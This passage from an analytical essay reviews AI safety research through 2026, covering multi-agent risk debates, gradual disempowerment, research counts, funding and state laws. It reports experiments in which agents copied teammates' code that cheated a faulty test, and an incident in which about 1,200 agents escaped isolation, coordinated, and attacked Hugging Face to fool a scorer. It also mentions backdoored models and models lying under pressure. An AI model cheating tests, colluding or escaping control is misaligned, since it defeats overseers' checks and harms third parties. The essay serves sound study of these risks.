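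Christiano also thought companies could look after people at very little competitive cost. He imagined an economy with an average savings rate of 99% and one person who saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to savings, the loss is even smaller. The share is multiplied by

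10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69,

so it falls by about 31%.

Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his account, a board of directors at first meets often with its automated chief executive to correct the system's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them, knowing that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but they fail to agree, partly because of antitrust law.

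Christiano replied that a system that keeps its board satisfied while leading everyone to their deaths is a central example of misalignment. Their disagreement was partly about the meaning of "misalignment", but they also disagreed about what researchers should do. Christiano wanted to reduce the sacrifices that alignment requires, so that boards would have less reason to give it up. Critch expected companies to work on that anyway, and thought one more researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could bargain with one another.

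Carl Shulman, who also joined the discussion, trusted governments to intervene. He argued that a handful of powers control much of the world economy and have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction. AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie would warn these powers' leaders that they were about to die. He accepted that the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't.

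Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would go extinct this century through a race in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3%. He expected each loss of control to be too small to make leaders negotiate.

Shulman's argument depends on advisers being competent as well as honest. One commenter described two military systems that sincerely but wrongly advise their governments to make hair-trigger threats, starting a war that people can't stop in time. Shulman doubted that anyone would hand irreversible decisions to systems so bad at forecasting. He may be right about governments that have time to test their advisers, but Critch worries about competitors who feel they don't have time.

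### Cooperative AI and its relation to ARCHES

In December 2020 Allan Dafoe and colleagues took up similar problems in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, which is about people and machines that could all gain by working together but struggle to do so. They divided the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding others, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation began funding such research in 2021, using an initial gift of $15 million.

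Critch praised the paper in his 2021 post because it brought together Dafoe, who studied AI governance, and experts on multi-agent learning. He hoped for more such "crossovers". He clearly considered the paper close to his own concerns, but his praise doesn't show that ARCHES inspired it, and game theorists had already studied cooperation for decades.

The taxonomy that Critch published with Stuart Russell in 2023 reuses the design of the ARCHES decision tree. One of its six types, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm for which nobody in particular was responsible. The other five are effects bigger than the developers expected, effects worse than they expected, willful indifference, the use of AI as a weapon by criminals, and its use as a weapon by states.

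In 2025 Lewis Hammond and dozens of co-authors wrote *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguished three ways for a group of AI systems to fail:

- Miscoordination: systems with the same goal get in one another's way.
- Conflict: systems with different goals harm one another or bystanders.
- Collusion: systems cooperate when people don't want them to, for example by keeping prices high.

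This work belongs more to the cooperative AI line of research than to ARCHES, since several of Dafoe's co-authors helped write it and neither Critch nor Krueger did. By August 2026 the topic had reached public administration. The Australian Government's *Risks and controls for multi agent systems* (2026) covers failures in how agents interact and how people govern them.

### Gradual disempowerment

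Krueger returned to the question in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), written with Jan Kulveit and others. They argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden leap in AI or an openly hostile system.

They argue that these institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, but also because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and until recently only people could write songs and newspapers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend more on lobbying, and a government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has more reason to listen to them than to voters.

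*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process close to the economic displacement in Critch and Krueger's 2020 report, ARCHES. ARCHES treated displacement as a step toward extinction, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* counts the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if people survive. The later paper therefore doesn't rely on the human fragility argument or assume an AI that humans couldn't stop even if they all agreed to.

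*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the scenario to three steps: people use AI widely, it displaces them from paid work, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The obvious remedy for this version of the problem is for governments to tax AI and support the people it displaces. Kulveit, Krueger and their colleagues give a reason to doubt that governments would keep doing so. States that live on oil revenue offer mixed evidence. Many of them are poorly accountable to their citizens, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, remains accountable.

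*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because the people losing their jobs would still have votes for years and could use them to slow the process. The objections from 2021 also apply. Honest AI advisers could warn people about a slow loss of influence, and an aligned company would still serve its owners. But people who own nothing would depend on the government, whose motives are in doubt.

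### How cheating spreads among agents

Until recently, arguments about large groups of AI systems rested mostly on stories and analogies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reported 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. In most of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, often with each submission labeled as accepted or rejected.

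| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| A record with a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In networks where they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Warnings worked much less well once the record had labeled a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment with small teams, 82% of agents still cheated when the warning came after such a label.

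These results support the 2020 claim that researchers can't predict what a group will do by testing its members one at a time. The same model, with the same instructions, went from rarely cheating to almost always cheating because of what it saw others do.

But some of the effect had little to do with groups. In the first round of one experiment, a third of the agents cheated before any teammate had submitted anything. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The habit also faded fairly easily. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the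 large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. If every agent had behaved like that, there would have been no cheating to spread. This is the result most relevant to the dispute between Critch and Christiano, and it favors Christiano's view that better alignment of single systems removes much of the danger, at least for programming tasks with one obvious way to cheat. It may not hold in every setting, since Vaid mentions another team that found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models.

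Vaid cites the 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues and a paper on reward hacking that Krueger co-wrote, but not ARCHES.

### The Hugging Face incident

Vaid had to plant the first cheater in most of these experiments. Four months earlier, in July 2026, a much larger group of agents had organized itself without a planted cheater during an OpenAI test of hacking skill that involved tens of thousands of agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, who had written the 2022 argument about human feedback.

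OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

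The investigators acknowledged that their data left out a small part of the activity. They also had so many long records that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and they said these agents were often unreliable. The rough numbers and the overall course of events are therefore more certain than any detailed account of why the agents under investigation acted as they did.

In the terms of ARCHES, this was a single/multi problem, with one company in charge of many systems. The main failure was one of control, and single/multi control is the only cell of the delegation grid for which Critch and Krueger had proposed no research directions. They had only described some of the difficulties. A procedure that safely stops one agent may not be safe for stopping a thousand, just as a hospital can manage without one doctor for a day but not without all of them at once. They also asked what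 it would mean to shut down a system that can first copy its code to another system.

The incident shows that agents can pool their work to reach goals that none of them could reach alone, even when their developer intends to isolate them. It is weaker evidence for the claim that aligning each system individually is not enough, because these agents weren't well aligned. Many recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

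Neither the incident nor Vaid's experiments involved rival owners with different aims, or people who could lose their jobs or political influence to the agents, so neither tested Critch's story about the boards of directors. To test it, researchers would need to set up agents that each serve a different owner faithfully and see whether competition still leads the owners to an outcome none of them wants.

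## 2023 to 2026: Which research topics and safety practices were taken up

Research on the safety of AI agents in groups is still rare at the main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* examined all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019 and counted 2,328 on AI safety, of which only 45 were about multi-agent safety. Safety research as a whole grew very fast over the same period.

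### How much safety research is there?

The team used a language model to sort the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced AI, but not fairness, truthfulness, reliability or explainability.

| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
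| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share of safety papers tripled between 2019 and 2022, but their number rose only from 9 to 48. The big jump came in 2024, the first year when all three conferences had submission deadlines after ChatGPT's release. The conferences also grew, but that explains only a little of the increase in the number of safety papers. If the share had stayed at its 2022 level, the 2026 conferences would have had about 115 safety papers instead of 999.

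The early figures may be too low, because a language model may miss safety papers that lack today's vocabulary. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The team did not rate how relevant each paper was to existential risk, because it found that language models do this poorly.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that no accepted standard existed, so ETO developed its own with subject experts and trained a model to find matching articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over those years but still made up only about 2% of AI research. An earlier ETO analysis, *The state of global AI safety research*, lists algorithmic fairness and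 gender bias among the notable topics, neither of which would count as safety in the conference figures.

More recent data in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. American researchers contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Their output grew by 66%, compared with 365% for researchers in China.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. Of the 9,439 papers it examined from January 2020 to March 2025, 1,178, or about 12%, were on safety and reliability. Any single figure for safety's share of AI research therefore depends on which papers are counted as safety and which as AI.

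### Staff and money

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, going by the team pages of specialist organizations. Technical staff grew from 300 to 600, and staff in policy and other non-technical work from 100 to 500. These estimates are rough and omit most university researchers who write an occasional safety paper. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated safety staffing at AI companies and suggested that all of these staff might fit on one transatlantic flight.

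Funding has grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. One 2026 grant, for a new alignment research organization called Resolution, was $160 million, almost as much as the 2024 total.

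Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving adds up to roughly $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of the entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, so the field could shrink quickly if that one organization decided to give less.

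### The 12 problems from 2022

Nobody has counted how many papers address each of the 12 problems that Hendrycks and Mazeika rated in 2022, but the conference count divides safety papers into 17 topics, some of which match those problems fairly well. Another source is *AI Safety Research*, a dated list of papers from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

| Problem | Nearest evidence by 2026 | Uptake |
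|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | 298 conference papers, plus 286 on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | Large |
| Anomaly detection | An established field; 53 safety papers on monitoring | Large field, small part of safety |
| Interpretable uncertainty | Mostly falls under reliability, outside the safety count | Unclear |
| Transparency | 657 papers on interpretability | Largest of all |
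| Trojans | Established research on data poisoning; no safety topic of its own | Changed form |
| Honest AI | 34 papers on scheming and deception; a large benchmark | Growing |
| Power aversion | No topic of its own; part of one benchmark | Small |
| Moral decision-making | No topic of its own; several benchmarks | Small |
| Value clarification | No matching topic or paper on either list | Almost none |
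| ML for cyberdefense | A field in its own right, outside the safety count | Active |
| ML for improving epistemics | One forecasting paper on the center's list, from 2022 | Small |
| Cooperative AI | 45 papers on multi-agent safety | Small, with dedicated funding |

Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the conferences from 2020 to 2022. Researchers then turned from altered photographs to chatbots. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked for similar work when they called for defenses against unforeseen attacks, including ones a person could easily see. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, also worked on a 2023 paper about attacks that transfer from one language model to another. But companies already had a strong reason to work on such attacks once the public started tricking their chatbots into breaking the rules.

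Interpretability overtook robustness in number of papers in 2023. This counts against the idea that the 2022 ratings guided the field, because Hendrycks and Mazeika had given transparency the lowest scores for both neglectedness and tractability. By those ratings, one more researcher on the topic would make comparatively little difference. The number of papers also doesn't show how close researchers are to what Hendrycks and Mazeika hoped for, which was tools that would let a person predict a model's behavior in various situations without testing it.

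The paper used anomaly detection as its main example throughout, but the last entry under that label on the center's list dates from November 2019. Newer work on monitoring has the same purpose. In 2022 the paper described the idea of an "AI watchdog" that would catch rogue systems early. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, later announced more than $5 million for 11 projects in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of them, at Apollo Research, is a monitor that checks AI agents for scheming without access to their inner workings.

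Research on trojans changed in a similar way. Hendrycks and Mazeika had called trojans a small-scale model of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Hubinger and colleagues put that idea into practice in 2024 by training language models to misbehave after a certain date. Safety researchers call such deliberately flawed models "model organisms". Only five of the conference papers were mainly about them.

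The request most clearly fulfilled was the one about honesty. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika advised researchers to separate honesty from accuracy. In 2025 the center released MASK, a benchmark that does this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and most of the leading models often lied when pressed. Hendrycks and Mazeika both worked on MASK, so it is good evidence that they followed their own advice. The papers on scheming and deception are better evidence of wider interest, but in 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside had already described honest AI as well known among safety researchers.

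Power aversion, moral decision-making and value clarification scored highest for neglectedness, and they have stayed neglected. The center's MACHIAVELLI benchmark measured power-seeking in 2023, and MoReBench tested how models reason about moral questions in 2025. The 457 conference papers on alignment training may also include some research on teaching models values. For value clarification, Hendrycks and Mazeika had wanted AI that could write original moral philosophy, but the center's list includes no such work.

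They had given a plausible explanation for this in advance. A problem is more likely to stay neglected, they wrote, if it involves values that markets ignore, concerns the far future, or doesn't seem respectable. Power aversion has the further disadvantage that some customers would prefer a system that acquires power because it would be more useful.

Cyberdefense has the advantage that companies and governments already pay for it. ETO gave it a separate topic page in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The OpenAI Foundation names resilience to cyberattacks as one of its priorities, and Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million in 2026. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked only for clearly defensive tools, such as threat detectors, and excluded programs that break into systems to test them.

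They had called using AI to improve leaders' decisions a tentative topic, which they would value less if it made AI more capable in general. Cooperative AI has dedicated backers, including the Cooperative AI Foundation and Macroscopic, a Swiss funder interested in cooperation between advanced systems, but it is not yet a large conference topic.

### Critch's forecasts for 2030

In 2020, Critch scored how neglected research areas were and forecast their scores for 2030. If the scores fell at a steady rate between those years, in 2026 they would be 3.6 out of 10 for interpretability, 2.4 for fairness and 5.8 for accountability. The scores concern gaps in technical progress, so counts of papers are only indirect evidence.

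The trend in attention to interpretability fits Critch's forecast. The conference figures can't show whether the commercial demand he expected caused the trend, or whether the tools are now nearly good enough.

Fairness is harder to judge. ETO's broad count includes much fairness research, but Strauss and colleagues found that only academic researchers still addressed ethics and bias in generative AI. If companies have largely stopped working on fairness, technical progress may have slowed just as generative AI became more widely used.

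Critch was probably right to expect accountability to remain the most neglected of the three. The conference count includes only 26 papers on policy and governance. Strauss and colleagues found that just 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes topics such as persuasion, medicine, finance and legal liability. Governments have written rules for AI companies faster than researchers have developed ways to check compliance.

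### Does it help to make safety measurable?

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a problem more tractable if it had a benchmark and researchers were making progress on it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues provided a test of this using ten failures that public benchmarks already measured, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce each failure while mostly preserving the model's general capabilities.

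The best methods worked on all ten. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method in a single attempt, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents with the researchers' ideas didn't help.

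Eight hours is very little time for a research project, so the comparison is weaker evidence of what experts could achieve in a year. But the experiment strongly supports the advice from 2022, because once people had turned a safety goal into a score, machines could do much of the remaining work.

Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from that. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reported that two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it.

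This gap matters because much of alignment research consists of judgments that nobody can easily score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) mainly warns that automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment with a serious error that neither people nor other AIs notice. A company could then deploy a misaligned system while sincerely believing it was safe. The paper is less concerned that an AI will sabotage the research, or that researchers will fail and know it.

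Some researchers think the field already focuses too much on what it can measure. In 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the startup Timaeus founded Sequent, a nonprofit that Clark described in *Import AI 461*. Sequent called the leading companies' approach "essentially reactive", because their methods work but don't show when they will fail. It wants reasons to believe that AI systems that behave well in tests will also behave well in situations that people can't control. Critch and Krueger raised much the same problem in 2020 when they asked which safety methods would generalize to far more powerful systems.

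### From a statement on extinction to state laws

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in deep learning, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two years earlier, Hendrycks and his co-authors had kept the word "existential" out of the main text of a paper for academics.

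Hendrycks's role personally connects the statement to the 2021 and 2022 papers, but the signatories had not necessarily read them. The statement came six months after ChatGPT's release, when many researchers were reconsidering how soon very capable AI might arrive, and it was short enough for people to sign without accepting any particular argument.

Company safety frameworks came closer to changing how developers work. These documents describe how a company will identify and control catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies had published one by 2025, following an international summit in Seoul the year before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

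Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting existing practices. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has promised.

Several of the weaknesses are in areas that Hendrycks and Mazeika had emphasized. Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks not yet identified. For loss of control, they usually described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they had. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Companies often said only that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and some had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

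Stelling and colleagues took their approach from a 2025 proposal by Campos and colleagues for managing AI risk. It may therefore resemble "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" only because both drew on the same older industries.

State legislatures have since required the largest developers to have such frameworks. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties.

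| Law | Takes effect | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo independent audits every year |

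California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and a vague framework is hard to violate. Independent audits could help. In 2020, Critch included them among the rules that applied to drug companies but not to technology companies.

The order of events partly fits Critch's theory that developers make a demand legitimate by showing that they can meet it. Companies wrote frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers then required them. But the frameworks were company policies and required no new algorithms. Koen Holtman had argued in reply to Critch that governments could regulate procedures without waiting for research, and the three laws mostly regulate procedures. A law requiring proof that a model could not escape human control would need the research Critch had in mind.

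### What caused the growth?

ChatGPT and the language models that followed are the most likely main cause. They gave researchers something new to study, and the timing fits. ETO found that research on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. Alignment training, red-teaming and safeguards together account for 942 of the 2,328 safety papers (40%), and most of this work needs a capable model that people can talk to. The 2020–2022 papers may have prepared researchers to see these topics as safety problems.

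Coefficient Giving said it was spending faster because of rapid progress in AI, the rise of coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and a belief that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. It also expected other donors to enter the field and wanted organizations to be ready. It did not mention any of the 2020–2022 papers. Much of the new money may come from people who became rich through AI. TNW, a technology news site, cited an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies could then depend on those companies' valuations.

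Specialist organizations and their funders can't explain most of the increase in conference papers on safety. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a connection to one of them, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 that the team could check. The team estimated that it missed about 10% of these connections, too few to change this conclusion. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 papers over the whole period, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. Even if no paper involved more than one of these companies, together they would account for only a tenth of the total.

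This leaves hundreds of authors with no visible connection to the safety organizations, and some of them may have chosen their topics after reading *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* or one of the other papers. Looking at whom they cite is the obvious way to check, and the team behind the count suggested it as future work. Citations would be imperfect evidence, because authors often cite a well-known paper to introduce a topic they had already chosen.

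The authors' influence is easier to trace. Hendrycks founded an organization that still follows a rule he and Mazeika proposed in 2022, which is not to pursue safety gains that come from greater general capabilities. Critch is one of two board members of the company that runs the grant process for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to distribute $64 million in 2026, although part-time recommenders evaluate the applications. Hendrycks already had a fellowship from Open Philanthropy while he was writing "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research", so the same donor helped pay for both the paper and much of the field that grew up after it.
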